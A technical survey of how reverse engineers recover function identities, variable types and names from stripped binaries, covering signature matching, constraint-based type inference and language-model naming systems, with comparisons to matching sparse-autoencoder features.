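These methods all need a compiled copy of the library. Researchers have also tried to match stripped functions directly to source code, which is much easier to collect. *Practical Source Code Recovery from Binary Functions Using Anchor-Based Retrieval and LLM Reasoning* (Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) retrieves source using strings, constants and calls, then uses its confident matches to identify functions connected to them by calls. This description comes from *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who built a related system called BScout.

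BScout decompiles each function and uses a fine-tuned language model to convert it into a vector. It does the same for every function in a source database and retrieves up to ten with similar vectors. A second language model picks one or rejects them all. Compilers usually place functions from one source file next to each other, so if the functions around an unmatched one have settled matches in a particular file, BScout adds other functions from that file as candidates.

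In one case, the unmatched function was a comparison function from Transmission, a file-sharing program. The correct source function ranked twentieth, outside the first ten candidates. The language model chose a comparison function from LMMS, a music program, which did a similar job but called entirely different functions. BScout discarded that match because LMMS was the wrong project, added candidates from the Transmission file that neighboring functions had matched, and asked the model again. The model then chose correctly.

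Li and colleagues measured BScout's recall, the share of true matches it found. Recall was 75.6% on stripped copies of small Unix utilities and 30.0% on ten large programs, ranging from 16.5% for Transmission to 67.2% for the photo editor darktable. Inlining is one likely reason for the difference. About a third of the functions in the large programs combined code from several source functions, compared with a tenth in the utilities. One darktable function combined three, and the outermost, whose name a symbol table would normally show, contributed the least code.

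The database contained the right source in both tests. In ordinary use it often won't, because a program's own code may be private and some libraries will be missing. A matcher can then at best report no match, and the reverse engineer has to use models that predict names for unfamiliar code. Abusabha and Hwang describe such models as a way to overcome the limits of known signatures.

On the large stripped programs, BScout's precision was 85.5%, so roughly one reported match in seven was wrong, an error rate FLIRT's designers would probably not have accepted. When a smaller language model chose the matches, precision rose to 95% but recall fell to 18%. When the team removed the language model and always took the most similar candidate, precision dropped to 25% and recall barely changed, so the language model mainly helped by rejecting bad matches.

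### Forged signatures

Malware writers set out to deceive, and *Issues with FLIRT aware malware* (McMaster, 2011) showed that a programmer can make unrelated code match a FLIRT signature. McMaster kept the first 32 bytes and the total length of a library function called `crc16`, and replaced much of the rest with code that printed "hello". Two spare bytes, which the program jumped over, were enough to restore the original checksum, because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. IDA labeled the forgery `crc16` and marked it as library code.

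Functions of 32 bytes or less resist this attack because FLIRT compares all their unmasked bytes. In longer functions, any code after the checksummed bytes is even easier to replace, since the attacker only has to keep the function the same length. McMaster expects attackers could defeat any signature method with enough effort. A reverse engineer who read the forged function or followed its cross-references would probably notice something odd, but people use signatures so that they don't have to read library functions.

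### Matching features between dictionaries

Something like FLIRT could save interpretability researchers a lot of work. Every new SAE comes with tens of thousands of unlabeled features. If many of them matched features in an older SAE, researchers could reuse the old labels.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the most favorable case by training SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. Features have no natural order, so feature 500 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 500 in another. They therefore used an algorithm to pair each feature with exactly one feature in the other SAE, maximizing the average similarity across pairs.

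Paulo and Belrose paired features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They did this once with the features' encoder weights and once with their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, the two SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Those for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

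The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared between seeds, using smaller SAEs with ReLU and the penalty on total strength. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the SAE trained on the least data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, and the scores of automatically written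 labels did not rise consistently with more data. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual tests while sharing few features with one trained on more data.

Researchers disagree about what the unmatched features are. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall into small groups whose combined span recurs across SAEs. Different SAEs might then be using different directions to span the same subspace. That would make the instability less worrying, but it wouldn't help transfer labels between SAEs, because each label describes a single direction.

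Another difficulty is that directions in different models can't be compared, because the models' activations have no common coordinates. Researchers can instead run two models on the same text and check whether a feature in one activates together with a feature in the other, as Bricken and colleagues did when they found a counterpart for their Arabic feature. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues showing that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even in different language models. But that result is about whole sets of features and doesn't give the fraction of individual features that have a counterpart.

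Even within one family of models, features can match partly because of how their SAEs were trained. Another team aligned SAE features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection used had started from the same random seed, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

### Copying a label copies the guess

This kind of pairing algorithm gives every feature a partner, even if no good match exists. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature whose label was about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to judge which texts would activate the feature. The partner assigned to this feature had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about single characters inside longer words. Copying the first label to the second feature would have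 been a mistake, like accepting the nearest BSim result without checking its score.

A threshold removes the worst of these errors, but a cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard. Two vectors with that similarity are about 46 degrees apart, so the features could easily differ on weaker activations even if their strongest examples look alike.

Better matching would not make the original labels more accurate. If someone shuffles the features of an SAE and matches the shuffled copy to the original, every pair has a similarity of exactly 1 and every label transfers correctly, but the labels are no more accurate than before. If a feature labeled "words starting with S" misses the words that a more specific feature has absorbed, its copy will miss them too. A FLIRT match, by contrast, leads back to a library whose symbols record what the programmers called each function.

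Writing a separate label for each feature gives somewhat better evidence than copying one. In Paulo and Belrose, two matched features with a similarity of 0.75 got separate labels. Both labels described percent signs attached to numbers, and they scored 0.95 and 0.97. They came from the same automated method, so they could still share a mistake.

Reverse engineers have the same problem when their signatures don't come from a library. An IDA plugin turns functions someone has already reverse-engineered into a signature file, which Hex-Rays offers as a way to carry that work into another program. If that person had named our example function `save_record`, IDA would use that name in every program that contained the same code, so finding it in ten programs would still give us only one person's guess.

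## Inferring a variable's type from how it is used

Signatures don't help with code the program's authors wrote themselves, because no library contains it. A reverse engineer can still learn a lot about its variables from what the instructions do with them. For example, if an instruction reads memory at the address in `rdi`, `rdi` must hold a pointer. Type inference turns each such observation into a constraint and looks for types that satisfy all the constraints.

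### Six lines solved by hand

Here is a short function in the same simplified notation as before:

```
1   rax = the eight bytes at rdi + 16
2   edx = the four bytes at rdi + 8
3   if edx < 10 as signed numbers, go to line 6
4   rdi = the eight bytes at rdi
5   call strlen(rdi)
6   return rax
```

The function's argument arrives in `rdi`. The library function `strlen` measures a piece of text and leaves the result in `rax`. Let P be the type of the argument, R the type of the return value, and F₀, F₈ and F₁₆ the types of the data at offsets 0, 8 and 16. The notation A ⊑ B means that A is a subtype of B, so a value of type A can safely go wherever the program expects a B. The lines then give these constraints:

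```
1   P points to a structure with F₁₆ at offset 16; F₁₆ has 8 bytes
2   P points to a structure with F₈ at offset 8; F₈ has 4 bytes
3   F₈ ⊑ signed integer
4   P points to a structure with F₀ at offset 0; F₀ has 8 bytes
5   F₀ ⊑ pointer to char; the result is an unsigned integer
6   unsigned integer ⊑ R; F₁₆ ⊑ R
```

Line 3 is informative because the same 32 bits can stand for −1 or for 4,294,967,295, and processors have different jump instructions for the two readings. Only line 5 needs outside information, namely the published declaration of `strlen`.

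Lines 1, 2 and 4 describe the same pointer, so their fields belong to one structure. Lines 3 and 5 settle two of the fields:

```c
struct s {
    char *f0;
    int f8;
    /* 4 bytes that this function never touches */
    ??? f16;
};
```

F₁₆ is eight bytes long and the function sometimes returns it, but it could still be a number or a pointer. R has to accept the unsigned result of `strlen`, but R could be a general type that also accepts pointers. A person would probably guess that F₁₆ is a stored length, which the function returns when it can to avoid measuring the text again, but the constraints don't prove that. The four untouched bytes may be padding or a field that other functions use, and the structure may continue past offset 24.

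*From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "orphan variables" to mean variables with few uses and no direct connection to a well-known library call. A constraint solver often has to leave them with a generic type, but learned systems such as DIRTY can guess their types from similar code.

Some tools use a simpler method, called unification, which treats every copy as proof that two types are equal. Line 6 would then make F₁₆ an unsigned integer, which is probably right, but only by luck. *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code* (Noonan, Loginov and Cok, 2016) gives an example where unification fails. A function calls `get_S` and returns null if the result is null. Otherwise, it converts the result to a different pointer type and returns that. When the result is null, the return register already holds zero, which is the null pointer, so the compiler leaves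 it there. Unification would conclude that the two pointer types are the same.

### Upper and lower bounds

*TIE* (Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011) gives each variable a range of types. The types form a hierarchy from "any type" at the top through "32-bit value" and "32-bit number" to "signed" and "unsigned", with "conflict" at the bottom. Each variable starts with the whole range, and constraints lower the upper bound or raise the lower bound.

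Some instructions give several possible constraints. For example, an addition may take two numbers, or a number and a pointer in either order. TIE tries all three, discards any that lead to a contradiction, and widens the range of possible types to cover the rest.

In one example, the source code declares a variable `c` as an unsigned integer. TIE inferred a lower bound of "unsigned" and an upper bound of "32-bit value", a range that includes the true type. The Hex-Rays decompiler of the time reported a signed integer, which seems to have been its default.

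Lee and colleagues measured both how often the range contained the true type and how far the reported type was from it, because a range from "conflict" to "any type" would always be right. On 87 Unix utilities, TIE's ranges were right for 90% of structural types, compared with less than 45% for Hex-Rays. A main cause of wrong ranges was careless use of types in the source code, such as storing the unsigned result of `strlen` in a signed variable.

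TIE has no recursive types, so it can't describe a list whose records each point to another record of the same type. At best it could report the link as a pointer to something unknown.

### Functions that work on many types

Noonan and colleagues' tool, Retypd, handles recursive types and polymorphic functions, which work with more than one type. The standard example of a polymorphic function is `malloc`, which reserves a given number of bytes and returns a pointer to them. A tool that gave `malloc` a single return type would link the types of all the objects that the program allocates. Retypd instead gives it a type scheme in which `malloc` takes a size and returns a pointer to τ, where τ can be a different type in each call.

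Retypd infers a type scheme for every function, starting with those that call no others and then moving on to their callers. A short list of special cases wouldn't be enough, because many programs wrap `malloc` in their own functions, and stripping removes those functions' names.

Retypd also treats reading through a pointer and writing through it as separate abilities. Suppose a program copies pointer `q` to `p`, writes a value through one and reads it back through the other. The types should allow this whichever pointer the program writes through. If a pointer's contents had only one type, the tool would have to give the contents of `p` and `q` the same type, which loses the benefit of subtyping. Separating reads from writes avoids this problem and also shows which arguments a function reads but never changes. Retypd recovered 98% of the `const` markers that programmers had put on such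 arguments.

Retypd averaged 0.54 across 160 programs on TIE's distance scale, where 0 is a perfect match and 4 is the worst score for a simple type. TIE's published score is 1.58, measured only on Unix utilities, and Retypd scored 0.51 on a similar set. Retypd's algorithm is complicated, but *BinSub* (Smith, 2024) showed how to get the main features of Retypd's inference from a simpler one.

Retypd's errors often start before type inference. For instance, if the disassembler mistakes a leftover register value for an argument, Retypd adds false constraints. Subtyping limits how far these errors spread. In Noonan and colleagues' early experiments, which used unification instead, one false argument could merge the types of unrelated values at every call to the function.

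### When the evidence conflicts

Constraints can contradict each other even when the analysis is correct. The programmer may have declared a union, which stores values of different types in the same bytes at different times, or written a cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as another type. The compiler may also reuse one variable's stack slot for another variable.

TIE and Retypd can both report incompatible types as a union. TIE uses SSA to give each version of a reused slot its own type, but at the end it combines the types found at the same address. A union in the output therefore doesn't show whether the programmer wrote one or the compiler reused a slot.

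Casts also make it harder to decide which type is correct. Noonan and colleagues describe a chat program whose plug-in functions all declare the same two generic parameters and immediately cast them to more specific types. The types Retypd infers can match how the parameters are used better than the declared types do, but the test counts them as errors.

Ordinary copying can also look like a conflict. In a simplified function from the compression program gzip, a structure on the stack holds two eight-byte numbers. The function writes them separately but copies the whole structure to newly allocated memory with one 16-byte load and one 16-byte store. *OSPREY* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) reports that IDA identified the structure as a union of a 16-byte value and an array of two numbers. Ghidra identified the original as two unrelated numbers and the copy as an array of four 4-byte values.

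The tool OSPREY assigns probabilities to the alternatives. Data moves between the original and the copy, a single pointer variable may point to either, and the same instructions read the same offsets in both. These hints suggest that the two are structures of the same type. OSPREY gives most supporting hints a weight of 0.8 and most opposing ones 0.2. If the hints were independent, each supporting one would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three hints for a structure and one against it would turn even odds into 16 to 1. Real hints depend on each other, so OSPREY connects them in a graph and updates the probabilities until they settle. In the gzip example, it gave a probability of 0.7 to a structure on the stack and 0.3 to two separate numbers.

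On 101 Unix utilities, OSPREY had 90% precision and 89% recall, compared with 67% and 76% for IDA and 70% and 77% for Ghidra. Zhang and colleagues counted only functions that OSPREY's analysis had reached, which may have raised its scores. On a second set of programs, raising or lowering the weights by 0.1 changed the combined score by less than two percentage points.

The method depends on correct hints outnumbering false ones. OSPREY collects its hints by simulating a sample of paths through the program, and some of those paths could never occur in a real run. Such a path might read past the end of a buffer and produce a false hint that unrelated data are connected. The mistake is harder to correct when a variable has few other hints.

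### Tracing a running program

Running the program is another way to avoid false paths. REWARDS, from Lin, Zhang and Xu's *Automatic Reverse Engineering of Program Data Structures from Binary Execution* (2010), detects calls to functions with known declarations. Each such call reveals the types of its arguments, as Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos explain in *Howard* (2011). REWARDS attaches those types to the memory involved and spreads them to other places the values came from or went to.

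REWARDS infers types only from code that runs during the trace, so it can miss many variables. Lee and colleagues tested it on a function that calls `strlen` only if its first argument isn't null. REWARDS typed all three variables correctly when they passed the function some text, but when they passed a null pointer, it identified one variable as a pointer and the other two only as 32-bit data. In their tests on five utilities, tracing a single run gave types to about 9% of the variables.

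A trace can also contain the same conflicts as the code. According to Zhang and colleagues, REWARDS would report a union in the gzip example even if a run covered every path. Howard, a later tracing tool, chooses a structure over a single large value when both fit, but it doesn't recognize structures on the stack.

### Five decompilers on the same programs

The tests above used different programs and measures, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. Soni, Dutcher and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers*, ran five tools on the same C programs from Nixpkgs, a large software collection. The tools were Hex-Rays, Ghidra, the commercial tool Binary Ninja, the research platform angr, and a Ghidra plug-in based on Retypd. They compiled the programs both without optimization (`-O0`) and at a common optimization level (`-O2`), then compared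 the tools' output with the debug information.

Accuracy here is the share of the original variables that a tool both found and typed correctly. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover only the variables the tool found.

| Tool | Accuracy, `-O0` | Accuracy, `-O2` | Correct if found, `-O0` | Correct if found, `-O2` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 35.7% | 49.7% | 68% | 57% |
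| angr | 29.4% | 28.5% | 54% | 37% |
| Ghidra | 21.6% | 29.8% | 70% | 50% |
| Retypd plug-in | 20.3% | 17.2% | 59% | 36% |
| Binary Ninja | 18.7% | 26.9% | 60% | 44% |

Once a tool had found a variable, it was less likely to get the type right in optimized code. Three of the tools still seem to do better on optimized code overall, but the benchmark covers only variables on the stack, and optimization moves most variables into registers. There were 28,564 variables to find at `-O0` and 3,492 at `-O2`, and Hex-Rays found 52% of the first set and 88% of the second.

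Pointers and structures were especially difficult. At `-O0`, Hex-Rays recognized 28% of the pointers as pointers and identified what they pointed to for 19%. The test included only named structures from well-known libraries, such as `FILE`, and Hex-Rays correctly identified 20% of them.

The benchmark doesn't measure some of what these methods do well. Soni and colleagues ignored the difference between signed and unsigned types, so a tool got no credit for the inference in line 3 of our example. They also didn't score the structure layouts that angr and Retypd build from scratch. They warn that the released Retypd plug-in may not match the published algorithm, so the plug-in's low score is weak evidence against the algorithm.

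In *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, a language model proposes a structure layout, and the system tests it by emulating the function on two inputs. The first input matches the proposed layout. The second changes the type of one field but keeps its size. The system then compares how far each run gets and how the code uses the field. On the six-line function, this could confirm F₀, because replacing the text pointer with an ordinary number would probably make `strlen` fail. It couldn't settle F₁₆, because the function returns that field without using it.

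Other functions might use that field, so LOHRE keeps a shared record of layouts. Across four optimization levels, it recovered structures with 57.9% accuracy. Without the shared record, accuracy fell to 41.0%, and without the execution tests it fell to 19.3%. A run can stop early for reasons unrelated to the field's type, so the language model still has to interpret the result.

### A type narrows the choice of name

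A variable's type rules out many names but doesn't determine the right one. The program compares F₈ with 10 as a signed number, so F₈ can't be `text` or `next`, but it could be `state` or `priority`.

Suppose a loop starts with `i` at 0 and continues while `i < n`. If the comparison is signed, `n` is a signed integer, but it could be the length of a buffer, a count of records, or the port at which a network scanner stops. The reverse engineer has to read the body of the loop to tell which. If the loop uses `i` to read successive bytes, `n` is probably a length, and if it tries to connect to port `i`, `n` is a port. This evidence comes from what the program does with a value, so using it is more like describing a feature by its effect on a model's output than by the inputs that activate it.

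Some tools include part of this information in the type itself. Lin and colleagues distinguish types such as `ip_addr_t`, for network addresses, and `pid_t`, for process numbers, although both are stored as integers. In one of Noonan and colleagues' examples, a function walks to the end of a linked list and passes a field of the last record to `close`. Retypd gives that field the type `int` with the tag `#FileDescriptor`, which comes from the declaration of `close`. The programmer had named the field `handle`, but `fd` would have fit just as well.

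A name can also fit the type and still be wrong. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Idioms, a decompiler based on a language model, presented a function that searches a hash table as one that searches a tree. It invented a structure with an integer at the start and pointers at offsets 8, 16 and 24, which matches every access in the function, but it named the integer `root` when it is the size of the hash table.

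## Machine-learned names for functions and variables

A variable's type rarely determines its name, but a model can often predict the name from examples because programmers tend to name similar code alike. *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `memset`, a library function that fills a block of memory with one value. In the paper's training data, the first argument of `memset` is named `buffer` more than 500 times and `packet` only 25 times, so without other evidence a model should prefer `buffer`.

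That habit fails on rare names, and more than half of the variable names in the same data occur only once, while the most common one occurs about 50,000 times. But Xu and colleagues found that over 95% of rare names consist of common pieces. For example, the rare name `ip_hdrlen`, the length of an Internet packet's header, combines `ip` with ordinary abbreviations of "header" and "length".

### Choosing a name or composing one

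Debin (2018) used a probabilistic graph to predict names from a form of the program close to its machine instructions. DIRE and its successor DIRTY used decompiled code instead, and DIRTY also predicted types. VarBERT used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. SymLM (2022) predicted function names from each function's own code and the calls around it.

DIRE, DIRTY and VarBERT choose each variable's name from a list collected during training, so they can't produce a name that isn't on the list. Xu and colleagues give an example in which VarBERT had to name a variable originally called `ip_hdrlen`, a name that never occurs in VarBERT's training data. It chose `duk_len`, and `duk` comes from an unrelated program.

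Other systems choose words and combine them. BLens, which names functions, has a vocabulary of 1,024 words. It can produce `convert_hex_to_int` without having seen that name, but it can't use a word outside the vocabulary. Generative language models build names from tokens, some of which are smaller than words, so they can produce almost any name.

### One function on its way through GenNm

GenNm, the system from Xu and colleagues, is a language model pretrained on source code and then fine-tuned (trained further) on decompiled functions. Debug information supplies the right answers. Here is a simplified version of their main example:

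```c
int sub_401430(...)
{
    memset(s, 0, 1024);
    v29 = s;
    *v29 = (n >> 2) & 15;
    sub_40197A(v29, n);
}
```

The programmer called the function `send_packet`, and the original names of `s`, `v29` and `n` were `packet`, `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen`. The decompiler generated `s` and `n` from the variables' types and the library calls that use them. The third line of the body is a good clue that `n` is a header length. It shifts `n` right by two places, which divides it by four, and `& 15` keeps the last four bits of the result. An Internet packet stores the length of its header this way, in four bits that count units of four bytes.

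GenNm receives the text of a function with a list of its placeholders and returns a name for each one. In the first round, the input contains nothing from outside the function. For the placeholder `v29`, the model gives high probabilities to `ip_hdr`, `tcp_hdr` and `udp_hdr`, which are headers for three different network protocols.

The called function can help decide between them. GenNm processes `sub_40197A` separately and predicts the names `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen` for its parameters. In the next round, it adds the first line of `sub_40197A` to the prompt, with those names filled in. If other functions call `sub_401430`, it adds those calls too, with their arguments also renamed. With this context, the model ranks the original names first for both `v29` and `n`. Including the full text of every caller and callee would require much more computation, and Xu and colleagues note that models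 do worse on longer inputs.

For `s`, the candidates are `message`, `packet`, `buffer` and `buff`. GenNm follows the data from `s` to `v29` and on to the parameter `ip_hdr`, compares each candidate's meaning with the names along that path, and picks `packet`. GenNm repeats these rounds until no name changes or it reaches a preset limit.

Context from calls was the largest source of GenNm's improvement over ReSym, an earlier system. But the names GenNm passes between functions are guesses. If the model had named the callee's parameter `udp_hdr`, that mistake would have become evidence for the same mistake in the caller, much as a false FLIRT match can cause another. Checking names for consistency wouldn't catch the error, because the two wrong names would agree.

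A separate training stage deals with the pull of common names like `buffer`. Xu and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on part of its own training data and sample twenty answers for each question. When one answer is much closer to the original name than another, they train the model to prefer it by lowering this loss:

```
loss = −log σ( β log[P(b)/P₀(b)] − β log[P(w)/P₀(w)] )
```

Here b is the better name, w is the worse one, and P is the model's probability for a name. P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. Suppose β is 1 and the model starts with probabilities of 0.1 for `packet`, the better name, and 0.4 for `buffer`. Both ratios P/P₀ are 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the ratios become 2 and 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.32, although `buffer`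 is still more probable. Using the original name as the better name worked less well, probably because the model sometimes could not arrive at it.

### Renaming variables or rewriting the function

GenNm returns only names, so a mistake can mislead the reader but can't change the code. *ReSym* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of errors models made when they rewrote the whole function. In one function, a field lies 8 bytes into a structure, but GPT-4's version reads it from byte 28. A smaller model, fine-tuned to turn decompiled code directly into source code, passed the wrong variable to a function call.

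ReSym instead uses two fine-tuned models. One names and types local variables, and the other names and types expressions such as `*(int *)(a1 + 28)`, which read a field of a structure. Because different functions use different fields, ReSym then applies logical rules to combine the predictions from many functions and settles disagreements by vote.

On the same function, ReSym recovered the structure's layout but not most of the original names. It predicted `Buffer` for the message structure `IxpMsg`, `type` for its field `mode`, and `streamPos` for `end`, but it recovered `pos` exactly. A reader of this output would know where each field is and roughly what most of them do, but might not realize that the structure holds a message. Overall, Xie and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.4% for names and 64.6% for types.

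Two newer systems, Idioms and SK2Decompile, do rewrite the function. According to Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, both fine-tune a language model on decompiler output. Idioms also gives its model structural information beyond the function's text and does everything in one pass, while SK2Decompile divides the work between two model roles. (Idioms is the system that called the size of a hash table `root`.)

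Kohli and colleagues tested leading systems of this kind on 45,000 samples covering nine processor architectures. SK2Decompile and FidelityGPT did best on readability and on similarity to the source's wording. Agent4Decompile did best at producing code that compiles and behaves like the original. It uses a general-purpose model without fine-tuning and feeds the results of compiling and running its output back to the model. Stripping the symbols mainly hurt readability. The survey leaves out systems that only predict names, so it can't be used to rank GenNm against the systems it tested.

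After Agent4Decompile's success, it is unclear whether naming still needs a specialized model. Xu and colleagues found that 42.7% of the words in GenNm's names matched the original, compared with 31.4% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and GenNm may not outperform newer general-purpose models.

### Naming whole functions

A function's name has to summarize everything the function does. *Beyond Classification* (Jiang, Jin and Lin, 2025) therefore presents SymGen, which trains a version of Code Llama to summarize functions before it learns to name them. A separate language model reads the source code of each training function, writes several summaries, and selects the one most consistent with the rest. SymGen's model learns to produce that summary from the decompiled code alone. Learning to summarize first raised SymGen's score by about 6% and reduced the number of times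 it gave a useless name like `FUN_876458` by 72%.

SymGen also hides the function's own placeholder, because the model would otherwise attend to a number that is only an address. The choice of input made a much larger difference than the summaries did. SymGen scored about four times as high with decompiled code as with machine instructions.

SymGen's wrong names are often close to the originals. It produced `check_dir` for `gc_ide_check_dir`, `get_time_left` for `ftp_timeleft_accept`, and `do_command` for `dico_handle_command`. Because SymGen builds names from tokens instead of choosing from a fixed list, it could have spelled `dico`, but that is the project's name, and the code contained no evidence of it. For `set_uint32`, a function that stores a 32-bit number, SymGen produced `assign`. Stripping had removed the type, and when the researchers put `uint32_t` back into the decompiled text,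 SymGen produced `writ_uint32_t`.

*BLens* (Benoit, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares naming a function to captioning a picture. It combines three existing ways of converting code to numbers and cuts the result into patches, as image models do with pictures. It then trains on pairs of functions and names, so that each function's representation ends up closer to its own name than to the other names in the batch.

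BLens adds the words of a name in order of confidence rather than from left to right. In an example with the name `convert_hex_to_int`, `int` has a confidence of 0.29 in the third position and 0.35 in the fourth, so BLens puts it in the fourth. That makes a second `int` in the third position very unlikely. BLens then adds `hex`, and finally `to` and `convert`. If the confidence of the best remaining word falls below a threshold, BLens stops and leaves the rest out. Benoit and colleagues use the threshold because a reverse engineer may need a long time to discover that a plausible word is wrong.

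### How much the test resembles the training data

All these systems do better on code that resembles their training data, and researchers can divide the same collection of programs in ways that make the test easy or hard. Xu and colleagues report the precision of three systems, meaning the share of predicted words that match a word in the original name or have a similar meaning:

| Test variables | VarBERT | ReSym | GenNm |
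|---|---|---|---|
| Other functions from the same programs in training | 50.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Other programs from the same project in training | 32.5% | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| Nothing from the same project in training | 20.9% | 23.5% | 29.5% |
| Original name never in training | 8.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

The last row overlaps with the others, since an unfamiliar name can occur in a familiar project. VarBERT's score in that row is above zero because a name from its list can share a word with the original. GenNm improves on ReSym by 5.5 percentage points, or about a third, but more than three-quarters of the words it produces for these variables still don't match.

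The results in the first row are high partly because of a leak between the training and test functions. A global variable's placeholder is built from the variable's address, so it is the same in every function that uses the variable. If the model learns from a training function that `qword_409abc` was originally `message`, it can give the right answer for that placeholder in a test function without examining the code.

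Duplicates have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues started with 2.2 million compiled functions from 33 projects and found that 78% were duplicates. Some differed only in the addresses of the functions they called. A search for exact copies would have missed these, so the researchers replaced the addresses with numbered placeholders before comparing. They also removed functions that shared a name, even if the code differed, so no function in the test set should have the same full name as one in the training set.

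SymLM's F1 score was 0.73 on its original dataset, but 0.105 when Jiang and colleagues retrained it on theirs. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the original words that the system found. SymGen averaged 0.277, ranging from about 0.38 on ordinary 64-bit PC code to 0.14 on MIPS, a processor design used in many routers. Duplicates probably account for much of SymLM's drop, but the two datasets also contain different programs.

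BLens shows the same decline within one study. It scored 0.77 when the test programs could come from the same projects as the training programs, 0.46 when they came from new projects, and 0.32 when Benoit and colleagues also removed components shared between projects. In the second case, about two-thirds of the words BLens proposed were right, and it found about a third of the original words. The 0.46 score still depends partly on shared code. The data includes about 80 OCaml libraries, and BLens was nearly perfect at predicting the word `ocaml`.

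Each split suits some purpose. Xu and colleagues point out that an analyst may already have studied other malware by the same group, which would make a test on familiar projects realistic. The lower scores are a better guide for someone opening a program by an unknown author.

### Recalling a function or working it out

In these results, "unseen" means only that a function was absent from the fine-tuning data. GenNm and SymGen both started from models already trained on large amounts of public code, which may have included some of the test functions.

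Jiang and colleagues tested for this problem by removing the last five lines from decompiled test functions and asking the original Code Llama to complete them. It never reproduced the missing lines exactly. This is good evidence that the model hadn't memorized the decompiled text, but weaker evidence that it hadn't memorized the source code, which looks quite different. A model might recognize a well-known algorithm and remember its name without being able to reproduce Ghidra's decompiled version of it.

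In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) wrote 20 new functions and kept them private until after the experiment so that no model could have memorized them. Asjad compiled, stripped and decompiled these functions along with 25 textbook functions, then asked Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, to replace the placeholders with descriptive names. Another model converted the predicted and original names to vectors and measured their similarity.

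For the new functions, the average similarity was 0.309. Matching the same predictions to the wrong functions gave a chance level of 0.237, and acceptable synonyms that Asjad wrote by hand scored 0.435. The model's score was a little over a third of the way from chance to the synonym score, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's was about halfway. Both models did better on the textbook functions, which is consistent with them recalling some of the names, but the planned statistical tests for a difference between the two sets were inconclusive.

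Asjad then replaced every occurrence of a placeholder with a random placeholder from the same function. A loop might now set one variable, test another and increase a third, so nobody could follow a value through the code. If the model had been naming variables by following their values, its names should have become worse, but the average on the new functions changed by about 0.001. For the scrambled version of a textbook function that counts the vowels in a text, the model still produced `vowel_count`, `index` and `current_char`.

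This doesn't show that the models remembered the functions, because they couldn't have remembered the new ones. Scrambling also left the arithmetic, comparisons, constants and the shape of each loop in place. A model could suggest `count` because something in a loop increases by one, without establishing which variable it is. Asjad acknowledges this possibility but didn't run the test that would separate it from general naming habits. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a contribution of up to 0.056 from the scrambled information, which is large compared with Claude's 0.072 advantage over chance.

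A model can also recognize a familiar pattern in code and use the names that usually go with it, without recalling a particular repository or tracing what the code does. SymGen's results on obfuscated programs fit this account. Its score fell only from 0.302 to 0.271 under control-flow flattening, which breaks up a function's natural order of steps. The remaining calls and constants may have been enough to recognize the pattern, although recall could also explain the result.

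Other results show that models do use helpful words in the input. Restoring variable names and types more than tripled SymGen's score on functions from device firmware. GenNm also improved when its input included callers and callees, a kind of context that Asjad's small, self-contained functions couldn't have tested. But copying `ip_hdr` from a neighboring function is easier than working out that a value is a header.

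### When recall is useful to an analyst

An analyst may not care how a model arrived at a name. If the model identifies a function as zlib's `inflate` from memorized code, the analyst can look up the source and skip a long piece of routine code, as with FLIRT. The model may also identify a version whose code, built with a different compiler, differs too much for an exact signature to match.

Unlike a FLIRT match, the name doesn't come with a reference to the library that supports it, and a lucky guess would look the same. In Asjad's experiment, a second language model rated the output's readability close to the maximum whether or not the input was scrambled, so readers can't use readability to detect a guess.

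Recall is most dangerous when someone has altered familiar code. If an attacker adds a hidden password to a public login function, a model might recognize the original and name the altered version `check_password`. The name would correctly reflect the origin of most of the code, but it could lead the analyst to skip the attacker's change.

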